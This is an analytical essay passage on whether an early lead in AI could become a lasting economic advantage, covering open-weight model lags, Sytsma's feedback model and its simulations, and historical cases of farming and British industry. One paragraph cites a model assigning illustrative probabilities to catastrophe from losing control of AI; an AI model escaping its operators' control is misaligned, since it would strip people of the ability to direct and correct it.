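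Most studies of companies find that pioneers do better than followers. *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages* (Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas, 2016) reports that a 1997 review by VanderWerf and Mahon found support for an advantage in 54 of 66 tests. Pioneers' real record is probably worse than these studies suggest. The available data may go back only to the first firm that succeeded, which leaves out earlier pioneers that failed, as Lieberman explains in the reference entry *first mover advantage*. A successful pioneer may also have had skills that would have helped it just as much if it had entered later.

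Gomez and colleagues followed 65 mobile phone operators in 19 European countries from 1998 to 2008 to see how long the pioneers' advantage lasted. Between 1999 and 2008, pioneers' profits before interest, tax and depreciation rose from 37% of sales to 39%, while followers' rose from 4% to 28%. The gap therefore shrank from 33 percentage points to 11. Pioneers also had larger market shares throughout, but that gap shrank more slowly.

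The arrival of third-generation mobile technology hurt pioneers' market shares and profits. Fast market growth reduced their advantage in market share, since followers could win new customers without taking any from the pioneers. It did not significantly reduce their advantage in profits. Each country had only two to five operators, so the pioneers faced less competition than they would have in most industries.

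Followers can save money by using what pioneers have learned about the technology and what customers want. Lieberman argues that a pioneer can keep its advantage only if it can protect its technology, acquire scarce resources early, make it hard for customers to switch, or offer something that becomes more useful as more people use it. Technology is hardest to protect where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to leapfrog the pioneer.

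### A ceiling on technology

A leader can also lose share if it reaches the limit on output that Davidson expects while the others are still growing. Suppose a country's maximum output is proportional to its land and energy, and the leader in the running example has a quarter of the world's total of each. When the leader reaches its maximum, it still produces 71% of world output. If the others keep doubling their output every year, they reach their own maximum just under three years later, and the leader's share is back at 25%.

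The others can reduce the leader's share without inventing anything or growing faster than the leader ever did. How long the leader keeps its peak share depends mostly on how much room is left to grow before the ceiling. At one doubling a year, even a very high ceiling might be reached within a few decades.

### How long AI leads last now

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly others can match the best AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a general index of AI ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service, had first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

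Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its developer released the weights a month earlier. Several other leading open models since 2024 were between two and six months behind at release, and the gap showed no steady trend. Followers have therefore kept pace with the leaders without catching them, like the second car in Kokotajlo's example. The leaders' actual lead may be larger than these figures, because companies often have private models better than their public ones.

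Other measurements give somewhat different lags. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of AI progress. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that the cyber lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

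The leading companies are even closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on Epoch's index in October 2026, and Google's best model tied with another Anthropic model.

If lags like these separated whole economies, the effect on their shares of world output would depend on how fast output was doubling. If it doubled every year, a three-month lead would raise a country's share from 25% to about 28%, and a six-month lead would raise it to about 32%. A three-month lead would again take the share above 70% only if growth were much faster, such as doubling every month.

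A country can be close behind the leader in AI capability and still be far behind in output. People can copy a model in hours, but they need chips to run it and factories to act on its instructions. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So a Chinese developer can be three months behind the best American model while China has about a seventh as much new computing capacity as the United States. The gains from an open model also go largely to the people who run it, who may live in a different country from its developer.

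A leader may earn much more than its followers even when the lag is short. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that many people still pay for them even though open models are improving. Once open models can do those tasks, the tasks become much cheaper. A company that is always a few months ahead could therefore keep earning most of the money from the newest uses of AI, even though each advantage soon disappears.

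## A model of when a temporary lead fades and when it feeds itself

A company or country that earns more from AI than its rivals can buy more chips, which may help it stay ahead. In February 2026 the research organisation RAND published Sytsma's model of this feedback. The model has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, and gives the conditions under which the leader's head start fades or widens by itself.

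Sytsma calls the second case a decisive economic advantage. The leader has one when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower could not realistically restore the balance in time to matter, barring a large outside shock. The term describes the direction in which the gap is moving, whatever its size, so a leader that is 30% richer than its rival can have a decisive economic advantage if the gap is growing. Even a leader that is 50 times richer lacks one if the gap is closing. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, a decisive economic advantage does not imply that the leader could force anyone to do anything.

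### Three gaps that affect one another

The technology gap, T, measures how much better the leader's AI and other production methods are. The deployment gap, D, measures how much more AI the leader uses per person in its economy. The hardware gap, H, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

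The gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = φ + λT × T + β × (the smaller of D and H)

change in D = ξ + λD × D + ρ × T − τ × (D − H)

change in H = ψ + λH × H + μ × Y

The term with τ applies only when D is larger than H, meaning that the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can support. Y is the gap in income per person. The table defines the other symbols and gives the range of values Sytsma tried for each.

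| Symbol | Meaning | Range, per year |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start: how fast outside advantages at first widen the technology, deployment and hardware gaps | 0 to 1 |
| λT | How fast the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λD | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λH | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
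| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |

A negative λ means a gap closes over time, because the follower copies, buys or invests. At −0.14 a year, a gap has a half-life of about five years, so a twofold lead in technology falls to 1.4-fold after five years and 1.2-fold after ten. Lucas's catch-up equation works the same way. A positive λT means that AI helps to improve AI, and that the leader gains more from this than the follower gains by copying.

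The income gap is 0.3 times the gap in other capital, such as factories and buildings, plus 0.7 times the sum of T and D. If investment responds quickly, the capital gap equals T + D, and so does the income gap. A bloc with twice its rival's technology and twice its deployment then has four times the rival's income.

### When use and technology feed each other

The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in the model and then fades. After that, doubling every gap would double the speed at which each one changes but would not affect whether it grows or shrinks. The head start therefore sets only the initial size of the gaps. Even the advantage from a two-year head start eventually disappears if the feedbacks are weak, while three months is enough to create a lasting, growing advantage if they are strong enough.

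How strong is enough can be worked out by hand. Suppose that hardware is plentiful, that the technology gap would shrink by 0.14 a year by itself, and that the deployment gap would shrink by 0.10. For any given T, the deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances its decay, which happens when ρ × T = 0.10 × D. So D equals ρ × T/0.10. Learning from use then adds β × ρ × T/0.10 to the technology gap each year, while copying removes 0.14 × T. The gap widens if the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

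β × ρ > 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014

In general, the lead widens if the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. If β and ρ are both 0.10, their product is 0.010 and the lead fades. If both are 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead widens. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. It doesn't require self-improving AI, and it can work even if the follower constantly copies the leader's technology.

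Near the threshold, a lead fades or widens slowly. If T and D both start at 0.1 and capital adjusts quickly, the leader begins with a 22% income lead. After 20 years, that lead has shrunk to 15% under the weaker feedbacks and grown to 45% under the stronger ones. A leader with a 45% lead has a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition, though it hardly dominates anyone.

The loop can also favour a bloc that starts behind in technology. With both cross-feedbacks at 0.15, a bloc that starts 0.1 behind in technology but 0.1 ahead in deployment eventually leads in both. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation of the American and Chinese economies. The United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI mainly assists human workers. Once AI agents produce things independently, China may narrow the gap or even overtake, because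 growth then depends more on how many agents a country has and how quickly they improve.

### When income buys hardware

A leader that uses more and more AI eventually runs short of chips or electricity. What it learns from use then depends on how much hardware it has. A second loop becomes important, in which higher income pays for more hardware, the hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves technology and raises income again.

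The condition for this loop follows in the same way. Suppose that the hardware gap would shrink by 0.20 a year by itself, the technology gap still shrinks by 0.14, and capital adjusts quickly. The lead widens if

β × μ > 0.14 × (0.20 − μ)

With β at 0.5 and μ at 0.03, the left side is 0.015 and the right side about 0.024, so the lead fades. Raising μ to 0.05 makes the left side 0.025 and the right side 0.021, so the lead widens. Sytsma chose the range for μ to represent annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The low end is close to spending on cloud computing in 2025, and the high end would be something like a wartime mobilisation.

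Scarce hardware therefore slows the leader at first but can later protect its lead, because a poorer follower cannot afford to build as fast. In a summary of the work, Sytsma argues that this protection could arise even if the technology spreads fairly freely. China's best AI models are only months behind American ones, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. In Sytsma's simulations, even the strongest and longest head start would by itself create only about a sevenfold gap.

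The model so far assumes that capital adjusts quickly. In a slower version, the capital gap moves towards the income gap at 7% to 12% a year. Half of any shortfall in capital then takes 8 to 14 years to make up, allowing for the extra income that the capital itself produces. This delays the leader's gain in income but does not protect the follower, because the boundary between a lead that fades and one that widens is the same whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly. At that boundary the gaps stay constant, so even slow capital eventually catches up.

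### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each run covered 20 years. The table below gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
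| 3 months | Fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The lead faded in a fifth to a quarter of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made extreme gaps more common. Between two blocs of equal population, a 100-fold gap in income per person would give the leader 99% of their combined output. With the same gap over everyone else, a leader with 4% of the world's people, like the United States, would have about 81% of world output. In the fourth column's runs, the leader ended up only 30% richer on average, which would give it 57% of the output of two equal blocs.

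Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λT, meaning self-improving AI. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the others, and the development flywheel drove two. The median time to reach that gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it, though some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. λT was equally likely to take any value between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the beginning. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-improving AI. A gap that large within 20 years is unusual even in Sytsma's model if AI cannot improve itself in this way.

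The flywheel does poorly for a similar reason. About 86% of the possible draws without self-improving AI would satisfy the flywheel condition if hardware were plentiful, because β and ρ can each be as high as 1 while the product of the decay rates never exceeds about 0.11. Scarce hardware stops most of these draws, so the result depends heavily on how quickly blocs can build data centres and power stations. Sytsma instead attributes the result to the narrow conditions the flywheel requires.

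The upper limit for λT is partly guesswork too. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software has recently been doubling in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automated research might make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma takes four times as the middle case, which adds three times the original rate, and assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5.

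λT may not even be positive. AI researchers might speed up progress only a little if they lacked computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used 27 yearly observations of AI companies to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. One method suggested that labour can replace it easily, and another that it hardly can at all.

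AI self-improvement might also be shared between blocs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario in which no bloc can sustain runaway progress alone, but the leading blocs can together because each builds on the others' advances. Progress would then speed up without necessarily widening any bloc's lead.

### Responding early and late

Sytsma also simulated two ways the follower might respond once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and to what it needs to build more data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing.

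Without self-improving AI, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. Medium denial did so in 67% and weak denial in 30%. With self-improving AI, the figures fell to 12% for strong denial, 6% for medium and 3% for weak. Even strong containment prevented the gap in only 19% of such runs without self-improving AI and under 1% with it.

Strong denial's failure against self-improving AI depends on how large an effect Sytsma gave the policy. It lowers λT by 0.06, but λT can be as high as 0.50. The policy can therefore make λT negative in only about an eighth of the positive range, and in the rest the technology gap continues to feed itself. A harsher policy might do better, if any follower could impose one.

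Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The support for this is strongest when AI improves itself. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if it began early, twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-improving AI, strong denial worked about equally well from any of the earlier starting points, and the strength of the denial made a large difference.

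The simulations also leave out any burden these policies would place on the follower. In reality, a bloc with a fifth of its rival's income would have to cut off the richer bloc's supply of chips, whereas today the richer side restricts the poorer side's supply through American export controls.

### If people are still needed

The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so more AI always means proportionally more labour. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect replacements. If it is below one, a shortage of one input limits output, however much of the other is available.

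The leader's advantage can depend heavily on how easily AI substitutes for human workers. Suppose the leader's AI does the work of 100 human workers for every person in the population, and the follower's does the work of 10. With perfect substitution, the leader has about nine times as much effective labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it has only 9% more, because both blocs have more AI than their human workers can use.

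An appendix to Sytsma's report allows for imperfect substitution and concludes that the resulting drag disappears once AI does most of the work. Under its formula, this is true only if the elasticity is above one; if it is below one, the drag gets worse as AI spreads. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67.

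Those figures measure how well one task can replace another, so they do not refute the assumption. If AI could do every task, it could fill any shortage, and human labour would never hold production back. But if even a few essential tasks still required people, such as work the law reserves for them, the leader's extra AI would add much less to its income. The model therefore applies to AGI that can do every task, and much less well to AI that can do nearly every task.

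### War and loss of control

The model contains no armies, alliances or third countries, so a follower whose position keeps getting worse never attacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that states would consider both sabotage and military strikes to avoid being subjugated by a rival with better AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that even a mistaken belief in a lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race.

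Sytsma's definition excludes large outside shocks. But if the follower attacked because it was falling behind, the widening gap would have caused the shock. A 100-fold gap typically takes ten to fourteen years to develop, which would give a nuclear-armed follower plenty of time to attack. The feedbacks that make the leader rich might therefore also cause a war that ends its lead.

The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption in another model of a leader and a follower. In its main example, the probability of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI is 80% if both countries develop AI at full speed, and 27% if both pause for a year while continuing safety research. These figures are not estimates of the real danger, because they depend on illustrative inputs, including an assumed 75% risk from a single country's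 programme. But if the danger were close to that high, a leader that raced to widen its lead would probably lose everything it had gained.

### How long a widening gap could last

Sytsma describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in the report's opening pages, but says in its conclusion that a decisive economic advantage need not be permanent. The simulations cannot show which is right, because they stop after 20 years and keep the strength of every feedback constant.

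Constant feedbacks also produce extreme results if they continue long enough. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the blocs. A leader with twice the follower's income would later have four times as much, then 16 times, then 256. Sytsma concedes in a footnote that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would stop at a very large but finite size.

How large the gap becomes depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose an income gap would widen by 3% a year, but each unit of the gap, measured in natural logs, takes one percentage point off that rate. The gap then stops growing at 3, which is a 20-fold difference in income. If each unit takes off two points, the gap stops at 1.5, a 4.5-fold difference. Between blocs of equal population, the leader would settle at 95% of their combined output in the first case and 82% in the second. Even a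 gap that stops growing can leave the leader with almost all of the combined output for as long as the feedbacks last.

Gan's model reaches a finite gap in a different way. The follower makes some progress through its own research, and each month it also closes a fixed fraction of the gap by learning from the leader. If the leader moves at a steady speed, the gap settles at the size where the follower's total speed matches the leader's. For example, if the follower's own research is half as fast as the leader's and it closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settles at five months of the leader's progress. Unlike in Sytsma's cases where the gap widens, the leader's speed doesn't increase with its lead.

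Catch-up may also get weaker when a gap is very large. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, tested this with productivity data from 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. The evidence favoured a model in which countries that are too far behind and have too little schooling fall further behind. Under that model, they classified 27 countries as being in this position in 1960, and 22 of them lost ground to the United States over the next 35 years. Parello and Venturini (2025), in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, found a similar threshold in data from 179 economies. Countries benefited from the leader's technology only if they had at least about a quarter as much capital per worker as the United States.

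By those standards, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income might be unable to catch up. But countries can cross such thresholds, and by 1995 only four countries in Benhabib and Spiegel's sample still had too little schooling to catch up. A large, well-educated country that fell behind in AI would also start from a much stronger position than the poorest countries did in 1960.

The feedbacks could also end, for example if the leader reached the limit that technology, land and energy set on its output. Suppose all the feedbacks stop once the leader's income is 100 times the follower's, and the logarithm of that ratio then shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.10 a year. The leader's income falls to about 10 times the follower's after seven years and about three times after 14. If the blocs have equal populations, the leader's share of their combined output falls from 99% to 91% and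 then to 76%. The leader would still have produced most of their output for decades, even though its advantage was temporary.

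## What early farmers and early industrial countries gained and lost

Farming and industry are the two best-documented cases of some people moving to a faster way of growing before others did. In a series of blog posts in June 2008, Hanson compared them with older transitions by looking at how much of the later population came from whoever moved first. The first movers' gains seemed to get smaller with each transition.

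The earliest first movers took over almost entirely, early farmers gained less, and early industrial countries gained least. In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson wrote that one probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Everyone now alive descends from groups of at most a few thousand early humans, and later waves of migrants out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Hanson estimated that invading farmers supplied only 20–50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals learned farming quickly enough to survive. He estimated that Western Europe had 18% of the world's population in 1500, and thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from those Europeans. He concluded that they had multiplied their share by less than 2.5.

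The industrial figure needs correcting. A rise from 18% to 50% is a factor of 2.8, and the 18% seems to be a share of output rather than population. The economic historian Angus Maddison, in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), put Western Europe at 17.8% of world GDP in 1500 but only 13.1% of world population. Starting from 13.1%, the gain would be at most a factor of 3.8.

The true factor is probably much lower. In 2001, Western Europe, Latin America, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together had 20.5% of the world's people. Even if everyone there had only Western European ancestors, which is far from true, Western Europeans' share of the world's ancestry would have grown by a factor of only about 1.6.

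### Early farmers in Europe

Ancient DNA has changed the farming figures since Hanson wrote. Geneticists can now extract DNA from old skeletons and estimate how much of a person's ancestry came from an earlier population. Archaeologists had long disagreed about whether farming spread through Europe because farmers migrated or because foragers copied them. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, the DNA shifted the debate decisively towards migration.

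The farmers came from western Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and spread across Europe between 6500 and 4000 BCE. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena et al., 2026) reports that their ancestry replaced 70–100% of the foragers' as the two groups mixed. The figure for early farmers in Spain is more than 95%, according to *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic*. So in most of Europe, the farmers' peak share was well above Hanson's range.

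*Bayesian estimation of partial population continuity using ancient DNA* gives a much lower estimate. It simulated the spread of farmers and foragers across a map and put the farmers' contribution in central Europe at 25%. The simulation left out all later migrations, and its estimate is below the share of farmer ancestry that most western Europeans still have today.

Farmers gained much less where foragers took up farming themselves. In the Baltic region, the shift to farming was gradual and incoming farmers contributed little or no ancestry, as *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* notes. The wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse were rich in fish and game but poorly suited to the farmers' methods, so people there added some farming to their hunting and fishing. About half of their ancestry still came from foragers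 3,000 years after the forager share had fallen much lower in most of Europe.

Olalde and colleagues also found evidence of how the farmers' ancestry entered these wetland communities. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 of the earlier men they examined had types common among foragers. But 50 of 71 people had types of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, that came from farmers. Most likely, women from farming communities joined the foragers and brought their techniques with them.

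### How the farmers' descendants lost ground

From about 3000 BCE, people with ancestry from the herders of the Eurasian steppe moved into northern and central Europe. In Britain, the sharpest case, Olalde and colleagues estimate that newcomers who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90–100% of the local farmers' ancestry. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* dates the change in south-west England to between 3100 and 2550 BCE. Farming had reached Britain around 4000 BCE, so the first farmers' descendants had the island mostly to themselves for roughly 900 to 1,450 years. At Hanson's growth rate for the farming era, output would have doubled less than twice in that time.

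How much the farmers kept depends on which farmers we count. Those who had settled in Britain kept 0–10% of the island's ancestry. But the newcomers had mixed with farmers on the continent, and in south-west England about 20% of the newcomers' ancestry came from European farmers. If the newcomers replaced 90% of the local ancestry, British and continental farmers together still accounted for about 28% of the total. If they replaced all of it, the figure was about 20%.

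The losses varied from place to place. In Iberia, people adopted Bell Beaker goods but still descended mostly from local farmers, according to *The return of the Beaker Folk?*. In Orkney, newcomers replaced much of the population, but male lines from the farming period survived, as *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports. In the Paris Basin, the local farmers were replaced by other farmers with much the same technology. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* finds that a population from southern France and Iberia had largely taken over one burial site by about 2900 BCE, around the time farming populations were shrinking in a wider "Neolithic decline".

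Most western Europeans still get more than a quarter of their ancestry from the early farmers, so Hanson's range of 20–50% fits the share the farmers kept better than their peak share. No state or army held these farmers together, and they had nothing like lasting dominance, yet they won most of a continent's ancestry and their descendants kept part of it for some 8,000 years. They were not a single actor, and it is hard to say what a farmer in 6000 BCE gained from having many descendants in 2000 CE.

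### Britain's share of people, output and factories

Britain's industrial lead rose and fell within about two centuries. The record for this period covers output as well as population. The table gives percentages of the world total, taken from Maddison. The last row combines Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

| | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 2001 |
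|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, population | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Britain, GDP | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Western Europe, GDP | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 26.2 | 20.3 |
| United States, GDP | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 27.3 | 21.4 |
| China, GDP | 24.9 | 22.3 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 4.5 | 12.3 |
| Rich countries, GDP | 21 | 26 | 28 | 45 | 57 | 60 | 52 |

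Maddison warned that figures for years before 1820 involve more conjecture than later ones. Some historians, including Paul Bairoch and Kenneth Pomeranz, disagreed with him about how rich Asia was compared with Europe. If Asia was richer than he thought, Britain started with a smaller share and gained more.

Britain's share of world manufacturing rose much further than its share of GDP. Its manufacturing share grew twelvefold in 130 years, from 1.9% in 1750 to 4.3% in 1800, 19.9% in 1860 and 22.9% in 1880, according to the figures in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, which match Bairoch's estimates. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5%.

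Britain's share of world GDP tripled from 2.9% in 1700 to 9.0%, then fell back to 3.2% by 2001. The accumulated gain was still large. Britain's share above its 1700 level adds up to about 840 percentage-point-years over the three centuries, assuming that the share moved in straight lines between the dates in the table, with one more estimate of 4.2% for 1973. That would equal about eight years of world output if output had been constant.

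Britain's share of world output fell between 1870 and 2001 mainly because other countries' populations grew faster. Its share of world population fell from 2.5% to 1.0%, which accounts for about nine-tenths of its lost share of output. Catching up by poorer countries explains little of the loss, since British income per person was 3.6 times the world average in 1870 and still 3.3 times in 2001. British output itself grew twelvefold over the period.

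### Could the United States repeat Britain's eightfold rise?

The running example of a country that goes from 25% of world output to about 70% depends on Davidson's claim that Britain's share rose eightfold. In his Forethought essay, he puts Britain's share of world GDP at 1% in 1500 and 8% in 1900. Maddison's figures support this, with a rise from 1.1% in 1500 to 9.0% in 1870.

But Britain's share had grown from 1.1% to 2.9% by 1700, decades before the water frame and James Watt's steam engine. If only the growth after 1700 counts as the effect of industry, Britain's share rose about threefold. The table applies Britain's gain over different periods to the United States and China. It multiplies each country's odds, meaning its output divided by everyone else's, by the same factor as Britain's odds rose.

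| Period of Britain's rise | Britain's odds grew by a factor of | United States, from 25% | China, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1870 | 8.6 | 74% | 68% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 3.3 | 53% | 45% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 1.8 | 38% | 31% |

Starting in 1700 considerably affects Davidson's argument. In the middle row, the United States would only just pass the 50% threshold for outgrowing the rest of the world, and China would fall short.

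Britain's gain was also slow, since a factor of 3.3 over 170 years means that its economy grew only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. Roughly half of the rise since 1500 came from population growth, which no country could repeat within a few years, but in Davidson's scenario robots and AI systems would take the place of the extra workers. The British case therefore shows that a first mover can multiply its share several times, but it is weak evidence of how large the factor would be with AI.

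### How the United States overtook Britain

In 1870 the British and American economies were almost the same size, but by 1913 the American economy was 2.3 times the size of Britain's. By 1900 the United States had passed Britain in manufacturing, with 23.6% of the world total. Bairoch's index of industrial output per person, which Macmillan reproduces, sets Britain in 1900 at 100. The United States was at 69 that year, but by 1913 it had risen to 126, while Britain had risen to 115.

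In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends mainly on how widely it uses general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which can raise productivity in almost every industry. Many earlier scholars had emphasized dominating a few new industries while they are growing fastest. The gains from a general-purpose technology take decades to arrive, so a country that was not the first to invent it has time to become the best at using it.

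In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, and American science was not ahead of Europe's. But American manufacturers in many industries adopted machine tools that could make interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to the United States training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and standardising what they learned. Britain and Germany had excellent engineers at the top but did not spread these skills as widely.

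The productivity figures fit the view that the United States was ahead in using machinery. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* reports that American industrial workers were already 50% more productive than British ones in 1870, and twice as productive by the First World War. Growth in British income per person fell from 2% a year to little more than 1% between 1873 and 1899, and then to 0.84% before the war.

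These figures fit poorly with the leapfrogging model of Brezis and colleagues, in which the follower starts out less productive. American industry was more productive than British industry well before the American economy outgrew Britain's.

Ding's account also leaves much of the change in the two economies' relative size unexplained. Between 1870 and 1913, the American population grew from 40 million to 98 million, while Britain's grew from 31 million to 46 million. The difference in population growth accounts for about three-fifths of the American economy's growth relative to Britain's, and faster growth in output per person accounts for the rest. Even if Britain had kept its lead in productivity, its economy might still have become much smaller than America's.

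Politics mattered too. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of Ding's book, includes a contribution by Daniel Drezner titled "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Western Europe's largest loss of share came between 1913 and 1950, a period that included both world wars. Its share of world GDP fell from 33% to 26%, while the American share rose from 19% to 27%. German output had grown by 2.8% a year before 1913 but grew by only 0.3% a year in this period, and technology does not explain the slowdown.

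### The rich countries as a group

The share Britain lost went largely to other industrial countries. The rich countries together produced 28% of world output in 1820 and 60% in 1950, more than 60 years after Britain's share of manufacturing had peaked. Historians call the gap that opened between them and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. In January 2026 the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asked whether AI could cause a second one. It compared countries' investment in AI, the performance of their models and how widely people use them, but made no forecast.

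During the first divergence, China and India lost industry in absolute terms as well as in share. In Bairoch's index, China's industrial output per person fell from 8 to 3 between 1750 and 1913, and India's fell from 7 to 2. China's share of the world's manufactured goods fell from a third in 1800 to 6% in 1900.

By 2001 the rich countries' share of world output had fallen to 52%. As in Britain's case, this was because their share of world population fell, from 22% to 14% after 1950. Their income per person kept rising relative to the rest of the world's, from about 1.9 times as high in 1820 to 5.2 times in 1950 and 6.7 times in 2001.

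The followers varied widely around these averages. Asia without Japan rose from 15% of world output in 1950 to 31% in 2001, but the former Soviet Union fell from nearly 10% to under 4%, and Africa's income per person grew much more slowly than the world average.

### Hanson's explanations for the shrinking gains

The day after comparing the transitions, Hanson suggested three causes in *Outside View of Singularity*. An outside view is a forecast based on similar past cases, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand.

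One cause is that fewer human generations now pass in the time the economy takes to double. Hanson supposes that first movers stay ahead for some fixed fraction of a doubling time, until others find similar innovations. A farming-era doubling took 900 years, or about 36 generations of 25 years, while an industrial doubling takes 15 years, or about 0.6 of a generation. If first movers raised 10% more surviving children per generation than everyone else for one doubling, their numbers relative to the rest would grow by a factor of 31 in the farming era but by only 6% in the industrial era.

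This argument applies to people, and Hanson acknowledged that it was sensitive to the length of a generation. Machines can multiply much faster. If robots doubled their numbers every year, each doubling would take about one robot generation, and people can copy an AI program many times in a day. A first mover whose workers are machines could therefore gain a large share of the world's workforce during a short lead, even if its human population hardly changed.

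Another cause is that people have become better at sharing information. An animal with a useful new gene can pass it on only to its descendants, so the gene spreads as they displace others. People who lack a useful idea can copy it and survive. The ancient DNA supports this. In Spain, where farmers and foragers at first mixed little, farmers almost completely replaced foragers. But farmers contributed only about half the ancestry in the Rhine-Meuse wetlands, and little or none in the Baltic region, where locals took up farming themselves.

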